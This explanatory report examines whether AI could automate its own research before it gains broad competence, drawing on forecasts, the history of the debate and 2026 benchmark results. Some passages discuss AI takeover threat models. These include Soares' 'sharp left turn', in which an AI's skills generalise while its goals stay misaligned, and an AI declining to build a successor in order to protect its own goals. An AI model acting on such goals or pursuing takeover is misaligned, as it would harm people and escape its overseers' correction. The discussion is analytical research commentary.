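People worried about hardware long before the present systems existed. John Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist, thought that only the world's ten or so largest supercomputers could run a human-level AI. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), he pointed out that their owners already had other uses for them and that a whole machine would yield roughly one ordinary human intelligence.

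Training a successor is expensive, but human designers face the same expense. A company willing to pay for a training run can pay for one that a model designed. A model that designs a successor without direction does so unaided, even if people pay for the electricity. The expense limits the pace and gives the owners a point at which they can refuse. It makes the system unable only in a weaker sense, because much of what AI researchers know comes from running experiments, and a system without the chips to run them can't find out which of its ideas are wrong.

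A designer also doesn't always need a bigger run to get a better model. A 2023 online essay, *Is recursive self-improvement relevant in the deep learning paradigm?*, argued that it mostly isn't, partly because each extra unit of computing adds less intelligence than the last and no clever rewriting can change that. A reader replied in the comments that this limit might not matter in practice if a system could get far enough on quick improvements before using up the world's computing power. Over a short period, the reader argued, many one-off savings can be as good as a fundamentally better method. The arithmetic supports this, since ten separate savings of 20% each would cut the computing needed for a given result to about a ninth. The total saving would be smaller in practice, because savings overlap and some that work on a small model vanish on a large one, but systems could still get well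 past the present level without overcoming the diminishing returns.

### Learning which research to do

Training works much better on skills where results come quickly and can be traced to a particular attempt. A model that practises programming can make millions of attempts and have each one checked within minutes. Whoever decides what a laboratory should build next may wait months for a result, and by then it is hard to tell which of many decisions led to it.

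Suppose a good judge of research directions picks the better of two options 60% of the time, and a bad judge does so 50% of the time. Over 100 decisions, the bad judge would get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5, so a score of 60 is only two standard deviations above chance. A laboratory that settles 20 such questions a year would need five years to tell the two judges apart with even moderate confidence. Training a network to match the good judge would take far more than 100 settled questions.

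Schlak (2026) interviewed Zitong Yang for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. Yang had defended a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford in March and was about to join OpenAI. He said that improvement still depended on people in two ways. First, people choose which part of the code to work on, because today's models can't take the instruction to develop a superintelligence and break it down into smaller tasks by themselves, as a truly self-improving system would. Second, models are bad at evaluating their own results. Yang called verification the "real gap on the way to autonomous systems", since a system that can't assess its latest idea may stall after the first round of improvement.

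Good judgment is valuable in this field because most ideas fail. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a 2023 essay by a critic of Yudkowsky, lists attempts to improve on the standard way of training: learning rules modelled on real neurons, layers that act as small optimisers, models that rewrite their own training data, and models that set themselves programming exercises. The essay says these mostly didn't work very well. Its verdict on the last one now looks wrong, because practice on programming problems that a computer can check has since become one of the main sources of progress. A sensible research director who read the evidence in 2023 and dropped the idea would have made a serious mistake, and would not have found out for a year or more.

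People get the same poor feedback, though, and some still develop good judgment through supervisors, reading and small experiments. A model reads far more papers than any student, and developers can turn those papers into exercises by hiding the results, asking the model which of two methods did better, and scoring the answer. This would help, but journals leave out most failures, and choosing the better of two existing methods is easier than devising a new one.

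Running many copies of a model also helps. If one idea in 50 works and a researcher can test one a week, the first success takes about a year on average. Fifty copies, each testing a different idea, have nearly a two in three chance of finding one that works in the first week. The copies don't need much judgment as long as small tests are reliable. But if an idea's value shows only at full scale, testing 50 ideas takes 50 full training runs, and someone has to choose which ideas to test.

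How much this matters depends on how much of AI research calls for such choices. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks most of it is "meat and potatoes" engineering, such as debugging and adjusting settings, which models already do well. But he also said that no AI system had yet come up with anything like the transformer, the network architecture behind today's language models (The Decoder, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, May 2026). Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, is more hopeful than Yang. He told Schlak that solutions to every obstacle already exist and only need refining. But even he, a founder of a company that has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI, gave it about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and 50% within five.

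Slow feedback is the most convincing reason to expect a gap. It explains why AI research, or at least the part that involves choosing directions, might lag behind the many kinds of work that give quick and clear results. Running a company and planning a long political campaign should lag too, for the same reason. A system weak at all of these would be less than fully general, and some people would say that general competence had not arrived.

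### The argument from animals

Chimpanzees are clever, but they will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. Hall calls this the argument from animals. A mind can manage well in its own world and still be far below the level needed to build anything like itself. Sceptics extend the argument to people, much as Chollet did, and say that anyone who thinks a machine could improve itself without limit should show how.

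Hall set out the argument without accepting it. He first distinguished building an equal from building something better, which people tend to confuse. A machine as intelligent as a person might be able to build another just as intelligent, but the second machine could do no more than the first. Being able to build an equal doesn't imply being able to build a more intelligent machine, let alone to keep doing so forever.

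Hall then gave reasons to think that humans had crossed a threshold that other animals had not. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but their technology hardly changed in 100,000 years, whereas modern humans have used their inventions to spread across the whole planet. He found the history of science even more persuasive. A single scientist has a limited memory, grows old, and may become set in his ways, but the scientific community has none of these limits and shows no sign of reaching a ceiling. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them.

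Hall concluded that self-improvement could not continue without limit until there was a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. He expected this to make any takeoff slower than Bostrom and others feared. His view is an early version of the competence-first ordering. He wrote that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He was wrong about the programmers because he extrapolated from the state of AI in 2007, when automatic programming was one of its least developed parts. Learned systems became good at programming early, helped by the huge amount of code that people had put online.

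The argument from animals establishes that there is a threshold, but not where it lies for a machine. Two facts suggest that it may not be far above ordinary human ability. One is that designers don't have to be better than what they design. The people who built AlphaGo Zero could not have come close to beating it. They wrote a learning procedure, and the rules of Go determined exactly who had won each game. When there is a reliable score to train on, a system can become much better than its makers. General intelligence has no such score, so designers would still have difficulty judging results, but that is a different obstacle from not being clever enough.

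Today's AI systems are the work of a community of human-level minds. Copies of one capable model could form a community too, but how much they achieved would depend on how different they were from one another. If 20 independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of spotting a flaw in a design, the chance that all of them miss it is less than one in a thousand, but 20 copies of a model that can't see the flaw will all miss it. Hall noted that new ideas often come from a maverick working against the whole field, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift, and a community of identical researchers would have no mavericks. Developers should be able to recover part of the benefit of diversity by giving the copies different instructions, training them on different data, or mixing models from several companies.

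A broadly able system might also choose not to build a successor. Turchin and Denkenberger list a "parent-child problem" among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement. A more capable successor may not share the goals of the AI that builds it, which is the same difficulty people now face with AI. If the system cares about its goals and can't interpret a model's weights any better than we can, it has a reason not to build one.

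### What Yudkowsky changed his mind about

By the early 2020s, Yudkowsky's critics were asking why he had spent so long on recursive self-improvement when AI seemed to be advancing without it. One of his published conversations with Ngo in 2021 opened with Ngo's complaint that Yudkowsky had been wrong about it. Soares and Bensinger gave the fullest defence the next year, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*. They recall that in 2003 neither neural networks nor anything else worked well, so it was reasonable to guess that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Anyone who understood it could then write a small, clean AI and leave it to improve itself.

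The redesign-first ordering made an assumption about people as much as about machines, which was that people would understand intelligence before building it. Instead, they found methods close to brute force that produced a lot of intelligence but gave them little understanding. Soares and Bensinger say this surprised Yudkowsky somewhat. Soares was unsure himself as late as January 2015, when he put the chance that deep learning would lead all the way to general AI between 10% and 40%.

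Yudkowsky has acknowledged the surprise and moved clearly towards the competence-first ordering, though he is the person most closely associated with the alternative. He said he could now imagine people scaling a system up to human level and beyond without recursive self-improvement or the other "old tricks" he had thought necessary when he argued with Hanson. Abilities might grow very fast well before any runaway loop began. He added that this made it more plausible that AI would stay for a while at an interesting level short of superintelligence, though he wasn't sure it would help anybody.

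He still thought architecture could matter. In an exchange with Ngo, he suggested that designs that make poor use of extra computing power are likely to need replacing for that reason, and that someone might plausibly invent the replacements before reaching general intelligence by scaling became practical. General ability had needed much less elaborate design than he once supposed, but it might still need more than existing systems had.

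Yudkowsky also claims a partial victory in his dispute with Hanson. Soares and Bensinger quote him as saying that "reality held a more extreme position than I did", because programs such as AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, surpassed human ability without needing to redesign themselves. His claim is fair for board games, but language models fit Hanson's view better. They owe their breadth to an enormous quantity of text that people wrote, and Hanson had insisted that knowledge of particular things matters more than architecture.

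The defence also includes a doubtful historical claim. Soares and Bensinger suggest that people at MIRI talked about recursive self-improvement mainly to show that AI could far exceed human ability, not because they were confident that seed AI would come first. A reader objected that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had intended to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan supports the objection.

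### The sharp left turn

Soares thinks a generally competent AI could become dangerous before it can build its successor. In a June 2022 essay on what he calls the "sharp left turn", he expects some team to eventually train an AI whose abilities carry over unusually well to fields far from its training. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world by itself, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. He compares this to humans reaching the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

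The turn is "sharp" because Soares expects good behaviour not to carry over as skill does. Suppose developers have trained a system to be helpful and honest in the situations they thought of. When it starts working in unfamiliar fields, its skill carries over because a false belief about chemistry leads to failed experiments whatever the system's goal, but nothing in chemistry corrects a goal that is slightly off. A system that seemed well behaved could therefore become far more capable and far less safe at about the same time.

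A learned system could jump in ability without being rewritten, when the general ability it gained in training reaches new subjects. Soares and Bensinger say that if the first general AI has a complicated, untidy mind, it may work out how to kill everyone with nanotechnology before it works out how to improve itself. They still give a decent chance to the older scenario, in which the first general reasoners study their own architecture and get a large boost from doing so.

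The evidence for such a jump comes mostly from human history, but Chollet's point about tools and civilization suggests that those gains may have come from knowledge accumulating outside the brain. Language models start with that knowledge, so they can't get the same boost by discovering culture. Defenders of the sharp left turn reply that current systems lack the right architecture, and that a system with a better one would jump even further if given all this knowledge at once. The analogy with human evolution can't settle this, because human evolution happened only once and brains and culture changed together for much of that time.

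The sharp left turn is also hard to reconcile with a long interval between the two abilities. The more a system's competence extends to subjects it never trained on, the less reason there is to expect AI research to remain an exception. A system that could teach itself bioengineering could presumably teach itself machine learning, where most experiments need only a computer.

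## Could AI research be automated before competence is broad?

AI companies can train their models on AI research directly, long before they train them for work such as nursing or diplomacy. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research first for that reason. A system that taught itself machine learning along with everything else would instead gain broad competence and the ability to do AI research at about the same time.

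### Why research might come first

The argument that AI research could be automated before competence is broad begins with what AI researchers do. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, describes their work in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. They look for ways to make complicated software more efficient, design and test training experiments, and build the interfaces through which people use a model. Ball thinks much of this work is software engineering. A program can also score many of the results. After changing some training code, a researcher can check whether it still runs, how long each step takes, and how well the resulting model predicts text.

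This kind of work is also easy to train on. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, point out that a lot of code already exists and developers can easily generate more practice because code is easy to check. By contrast, a model learning to calm a frightened patient has few recorded examples and no automatic score, and its mistakes can hurt the patient. Physical work needs a robot, which can't practise a thousand times faster than real time.

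Finally, AI companies have a stronger motive to automate their own work than anyone else's. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, a method that cuts the bill by 1% saves $100 million a year, and its engineers can start using it the same week. Better research also improves every other product, so a company that wants a good AI lawyer might find it quicker to build a good AI researcher first. Ball notes that every leading laboratory's public roadmap includes agents that build their own next versions. He reported that OpenAI planned to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated workforce in about two years.

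If all three steps hold, AI could become strong at AI research while still being weak at physical, social and long-running work. Broad competence would come later, when the automated researchers worked out how to train for law or medicine. But choosing a research direction is itself long-running work with slow feedback. The argument therefore explains much better why AI might take over engineering and experiments that people specify than why it would soon choose the research direction or build a successor unaided.

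### Research by many narrow systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, describes how AI research could be automated without any generally intelligent machine. He calls his model Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program, such as translating a letter or finding a better layout for a neural network.

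Drexler divides AI development into tasks such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. They are only loosely connected, and none requires competence at everything. A program that searches for architectures has no use for contract law. In a simple case, the loop might go like this:

1. One system proposes network layouts, another prepares training data, another runs the training, and another tests the products.
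2. The layout system finds a design that learns the same tasks with half the computing.
3. Developers use this design to train new versions of all four systems.
4. The new versions do their jobs better, so the next improvement comes sooner.

Each program in the process is a fixed product that developers can test and replace. None of them rewrites itself or understands the whole process. Improvement is still recursive, because the products of research are used in further research. People can keep any role they like, and Drexler expected them to move gradually from technical work to describing what they want and judging the results.

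He also drew a counterargument from the older takeover stories, in which a seed AI becomes good at AI development before it becomes good at strategy or persuasion. He argued that developers with such a system would have little reason to seal it inside one program and let it rewrite itself, when they could use it to speed up their ordinary research. They would then get any service they wanted without building a general agent. He added that optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

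Drexler argues that if advances in AI will eventually automate every human task, they will automate the remaining tasks in AI research too. This doesn't show that AI research will be automated before other work, because the same reasoning applies to any job, including nursing. In his modest examples from 2017, programs searched for better training settings, learning rules and network layouts, but people had to define the range to search. He expected new search ranges, and fundamental innovations generally, to depend on human insight for some time.

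Companies have since found it more practical to train one large model on varied material and adapt it than to build a specialist for every task. The Claude that fixes training jobs at Anthropic also answers questions about tax and Shakespeare. This counts against the research-first ordering, because the cheapest way to get a good AI researcher has been to start with a model that knows something about nearly everything. But a model with broad knowledge may not be broadly competent, and companies still decide which skills it practises most after pretraining. The work can also follow Drexler's pattern, with many copies of a model doing separate jobs and checking one another.

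### The milestones of AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, gave dates for the automation of AI research. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In its story, a fictional company called OpenBrain focuses on models that speed up AI research, to beat its American and Chinese rivals. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path to superintelligence into four milestones. The dates are from the version of the story in which OpenBrain keeps racing.

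| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, 30 times as fast | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's whole job, 30 times as fast | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

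For the first three, the company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, using only 5% of its computing budget.

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into carrying out experiments, which includes writing code, running it and watching for faults, and research taste, the skill of having ideas, deciding which to try and interpreting the results. They expect coding to be automated first because there is less data on taste and it is harder to score. They guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but progress in AI software only about five times as fast, because experiments would still take time and people would still decide what to try next.

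There is a little evidence that taste matters. In one survey, eight current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, all friends of the people who ran it, estimated how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best people instead of its average ones. The median answer was 6.25 times. The sample is very small, and the figure covers engineering skill as well as taste.

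The order of the milestones follows partly from their definitions. A system can't do the best researcher's whole job without being able to do the coding, and it can't surpass people at every cognitive task while being worse than them at AI research. The real forecast is that there will be gaps between the milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one, leaving no gap between the first two milestones. They gave 55% to a gap that new training exercises could close, such as managing a team of coding agents that has to reproduce a published paper. The remaining 30% went to a gap that poses a scientific problem. For example, research might be so much harder to score than code that someone has to invent a new training method.

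None of the four milestones corresponds to general competence. In the story, the leading model of late 2025 is already "good at many things but great at helping with AI research", and has expert knowledge of every field. A model like that could become generally competent well before August 2027. AI 2027 is clearly a research-first story only if general competence means surpassing people at everything. Eli Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, the fiftieth episode of an AI safety podcast, that the group forecast coding separately because it wanted to know when AI research would be automated, since very fast progress might follow. That reason has little to do with whether automated research or general competence comes first.

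### How the 2025 predictions did

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The group calculated the 65% figure by averaging by category, because almost half of the individual predictions were about computing power. A plain average of those predictions gives 75%.

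The scenario's specific predictions were mixed in accuracy. It predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test built from real bug reports, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best system reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI sped up software research less than predicted. The forecasters had overestimated the speedup at the start of 2025, before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Their estimate for the end of the year was roughly what they had originally assumed for the start. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, moved the forecast date for full automation of coding three to five years later, partly because the earlier speedup estimates had been too high.

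The grading supports one part of the research-first argument. The forecasters reported that AI was helping a lot with coding but less with other parts of AI research, which is the order they expected. In the scenario, the late-2025 model was also better at helping with AI research than at other things, but when the group commented on that prediction, they compared coding only with the rest of AI research. The grades therefore can't show whether AI was better at research than at other work. Revenue was ahead of schedule and research speed was behind it, which might suggest that AI was becoming useful faster outside the laboratories than inside them, but this is weak evidence because some of the industry's revenue comes from selling coding tools.

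### Why the abilities might arrive together

Open-ended research may need the same judgment as other hard work. Lifland told Filan that when the group began writing in 2024, Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at most things except "long-horizon agency", by which he meant keeping a long task on course by noticing mistakes, breaking the problem down, judging progress and changing approach. Lifland argues that these skills help with many kinds of tasks. He expects that going from tasks that take a person 100 years to tasks that take 500 will be easier, in some sense, than going from one minute to five, because a system that can do 100 years of work already has most of the skills it needs.

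If long-horizon agency is the main thing missing, then training that supplies it should help with a complicated lawsuit or the reorganisation of a hospital as well as a research programme. AI research would then not be automated long before other complex work. But a model may learn these skills in a way that works only for the tasks it practised. For example, a coding agent learns to run the tests after every change, but a negotiation has no such tests. Whether broad competence arrives together with the ability to automate AI research therefore depends on how well skills learned in software carry over to other work, and Lifland's argument relies on them carrying over well.

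A system could build a better successor without being competent in every field the successor is trained in. Most people who build AI systems can't judge legal advice, for instance, but they can pay lawyers to write examples and mark answers. An automated research department with a budget could do the same. It would need to know whom to ask and how to use the answers, which takes much less expertise than a lawyer has.

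A separate objection is that success on scored tasks may not carry over to real research. In a benchmark, somebody has already picked the problem, narrowed it and written the scoring rule. An engineer at an AI company may start with a vague request, a huge existing codebase and colleagues who disagree about what they want. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the AI 2027 timelines, explains its doubts in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, where it adopted a forecast with two parts: how long models will take to reach the top of RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems, and how long it will then take to get everything else a superhuman coder needs in a real laboratory. Its median date for a superhuman coder was November 2033, more than six years later than in the AI 2027 scenario.

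The gap should be wider still for choosing research questions. A model might be excellent at lowering a small network's error in eight hours but unable to judge whether a lower error on that test is worth pursuing. Research-first forecasters can reply that earlier obstacles of this kind were overcome within years. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that people without AI help would need about five years to close the gap even if it were a scientific problem, and they expect superhuman AI coders to shorten that considerably.

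Some researchers would prefer to keep people involved in AI research. In the Meta paper *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that full self-improvement is dangerous and may take time to achieve. They want developers to train systems to do research with people, from the first ideas to the experiments, which they consider safer and more achievable. A company that followed their advice might have broadly competent systems for years before any of them built a successor unaided, because it had chosen to keep people in charge of the research.

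### No single moment of arrival

In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen in one recognisable event, that in an important sense it is already happening, and that almost all of it will take place out of public view. If he is right, there may be no particular day on which it arrives, which makes it harder to say whether it comes before broad competence. He compares the public to someone standing beside a road as a Bugatti passes at 200 miles per hour and, a few minutes later, another passes at 300. The difference is enormous to anyone inside the car, but the bystander just sees two very fast cars. AI progress could speed up just as much without most people noticing.

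In Ball's other scenario, automated research changes what AI systems are, and anybody would notice it. He compares this to the second Bugatti teaching itself to fly and then working out how to cut its own price by 99%. Ball says we don't know which scenario is closer to the truth. He asks readers to assume that substantial automation is near rather than trying to prove it, on the grounds that models are already good at engineering and that the companies are telling the truth about how much code the models write.

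On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it said had helped to build itself. According to the company's statement, which Ball quotes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, OpenAI's staff had used early versions of the model to improve its training and support its release. On the five-step scale, this is help for human researchers, perhaps with some of the engineering. CSET finds that some observers see such cases as the early stages of the feedback loop that Good described, while others see people using a new tool, much as they have long used compilers to write better compilers.

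Ball's point makes arrival dates a poor way to tell which ability comes first, but we can still compare the two at the same date. Suppose that in some future year AI systems can do 80% of an AI laboratory's work, measured in human working hours, but only 30% of other cognitive work. The automation of AI research would then be well ahead, even if nobody could say exactly when it took the lead.

### Telling the two orderings apart

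Many of the figures that AI companies publish are consistent with either automated AI research or broad competence arriving first. For example, AI would write a growing share of the code in both cases, since a broadly competent system would write code too.

A contest between AI and human-led research teams would be more informative. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, predicts that within a year an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led model research given equal time and computing power. Only two of the report's ten predictions from the year before came fully true. If an AI team did win while the same models still failed at most unfamiliar office work, that would be strong evidence that AI research can be automated before competence is broad. If models could take up most kinds of office work after a short induction but kept losing the research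 contest, broad competence would be ahead.

Developers could also test whether skill at AI research and broad competence depend on the same underlying abilities. They could train a model intensively on AI research, then give it long tasks in unrelated fields, such as planning a city's bus network, without training it for them. If it improved about as much on those tasks as it did at research, the two would probably arrive together. If it improved only at research, a company could automate its AI research without producing a generally competent system.

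Records of how a system became broadly competent would be more direct evidence. If automated research came first, AI systems doing research would have devised the training that made the system broadly competent, and people would have approved the plans or merely paid for the computing. If broad competence came first, people would have chosen that training, and the system would have learned medicine and law before it could usefully decide what a laboratory should try next.

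## How broad is the competence of today's systems?

Language models can already answer hard questions about medicine and law, but general competence also means doing the work and learning unfamiliar work quickly. Tests of these abilities gave very uneven results in 2026. The strongest models learned new puzzle games and solved them in fewer moves than a typical person. But in a June test of computer tasks that typically take a person an hour or two, the best model finished only about a fifth.

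### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what each control does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built the games from basic notions that need no schooling, and people solved all 135. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

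The score rewards efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the model used, squares the result and caps it at 100%. If a person needs 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A model with a total of 60% may therefore have solved more than 60% of the games, but used more actions than a person needs.

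ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the record when it grows long. The choice of harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning without the adapter.

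ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies because it gives every model the same interface, and thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter score seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because human players don't lose their train of thought between moves. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. It makes no sense to compare one model's adapter score with another's Standard score. TNW admitted that its launch coverage did this, setting Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that preserving the reasoning and condensing the record tripled Sol's score.

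The gap between harnesses was still there at the end of the year. The figures below come from *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) article on the foundation's December results, and from ARC Prize's announcement about Astra and its leaderboard.

| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
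| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, after the format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted that the company could have trained the model on puzzles of the same type, though nobody outside the company knows whether it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. ARC Prize also notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Even so, the models had to work out games they had not seen, which hardly any of them could do in March.

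### Exams and office work

Expert exams cover a much wider range of subjects. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in early 2025, has 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be hard for AI. The best models at the time got fewer than one in ten right, and later models have done far better. In mathematics, OpenAI claims that *GPT-6 Astra* scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level problems. But exams leave out much of what a job involves, such as finding the relevant facts, noticing when they change and deciding when the work is finished.

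*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, tests these parts of a job. It has 108 computer tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent has to claim expenses through an old company website. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a message that arrives midway, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

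The tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent's partial score is its average credit across all tasks, and its full completion rate is the share of tasks on which it earned all the credit. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the paper, got a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. The completed tasks account for 20.6 of the 54.8 points, so it earned only about 43% of the credit on the others on average, which means it was missing more than the last step.

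Opus 4.8 could operate the programs well enough, scoring 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld test, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. On the long tasks, agents dropped constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. They almost never fully completed the longest tasks. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported similar results for a model with more than a trillion weights, which scored 21.2% for full completion and 53.3% with partial credit. Newer models have probably passed these figures, since OpenAI says Astra is the best yet at using computers.

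The newest models are still unreliable at other office work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got the top score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, with 53.9%. According to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would get about 91% right on each attempt. An analyst with that error rate, about one wrong answer in eleven, would need constant checking.

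A broader test, Agents' Last Exam, has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 on it by 5.5 points in partial credit, but that lead doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

Some skills have spread to tasks that developers didn't train for directly. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 controls robots better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks the model was never explicitly trained to do. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. This report doesn't count physical work as general competence, but the improvement is evidence that learned skills can carry over to quite different tasks.

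### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method:

1. METR collects over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled people to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed.
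2. A model with a suitable scaffold attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

We can write such a curve as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness. If h is 4 hours and k is 1, the model has a 50% chance of success on a four-hour task, 80% on a one-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Real curves can be flatter. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80%.

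These lengths refer to human working time, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and gave 50% horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, from the end of that year. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made recent models look up to 20% better. Its later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May.

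METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and its original tasks went up to only 16 hours. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and one or two results can change the estimate a lot. Adding longer tasks is expensive because a skilled person may need several days to complete each one.

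Even a precise time horizon for software would be a poor guide to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its software tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no such score. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and also when METR judged the whole result instead of using automatic scoring. The human testers started with no background on the project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might do it much faster.

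The Claude models give an idea of how much competence can differ between software and other computer work. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, yet Opus 4.8, a later model, finished only a fifth of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, whose median length is 1.6 hours. OSWorld's all-or-nothing scoring may account for part of this gap. The rest probably comes from the tasks themselves, which involve scattered information and changes midway.

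### The ten abilities of an educated adult

Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues tried to measure breadth directly in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on decades of psychological testing, and gave each a maximum of 10 points.

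| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
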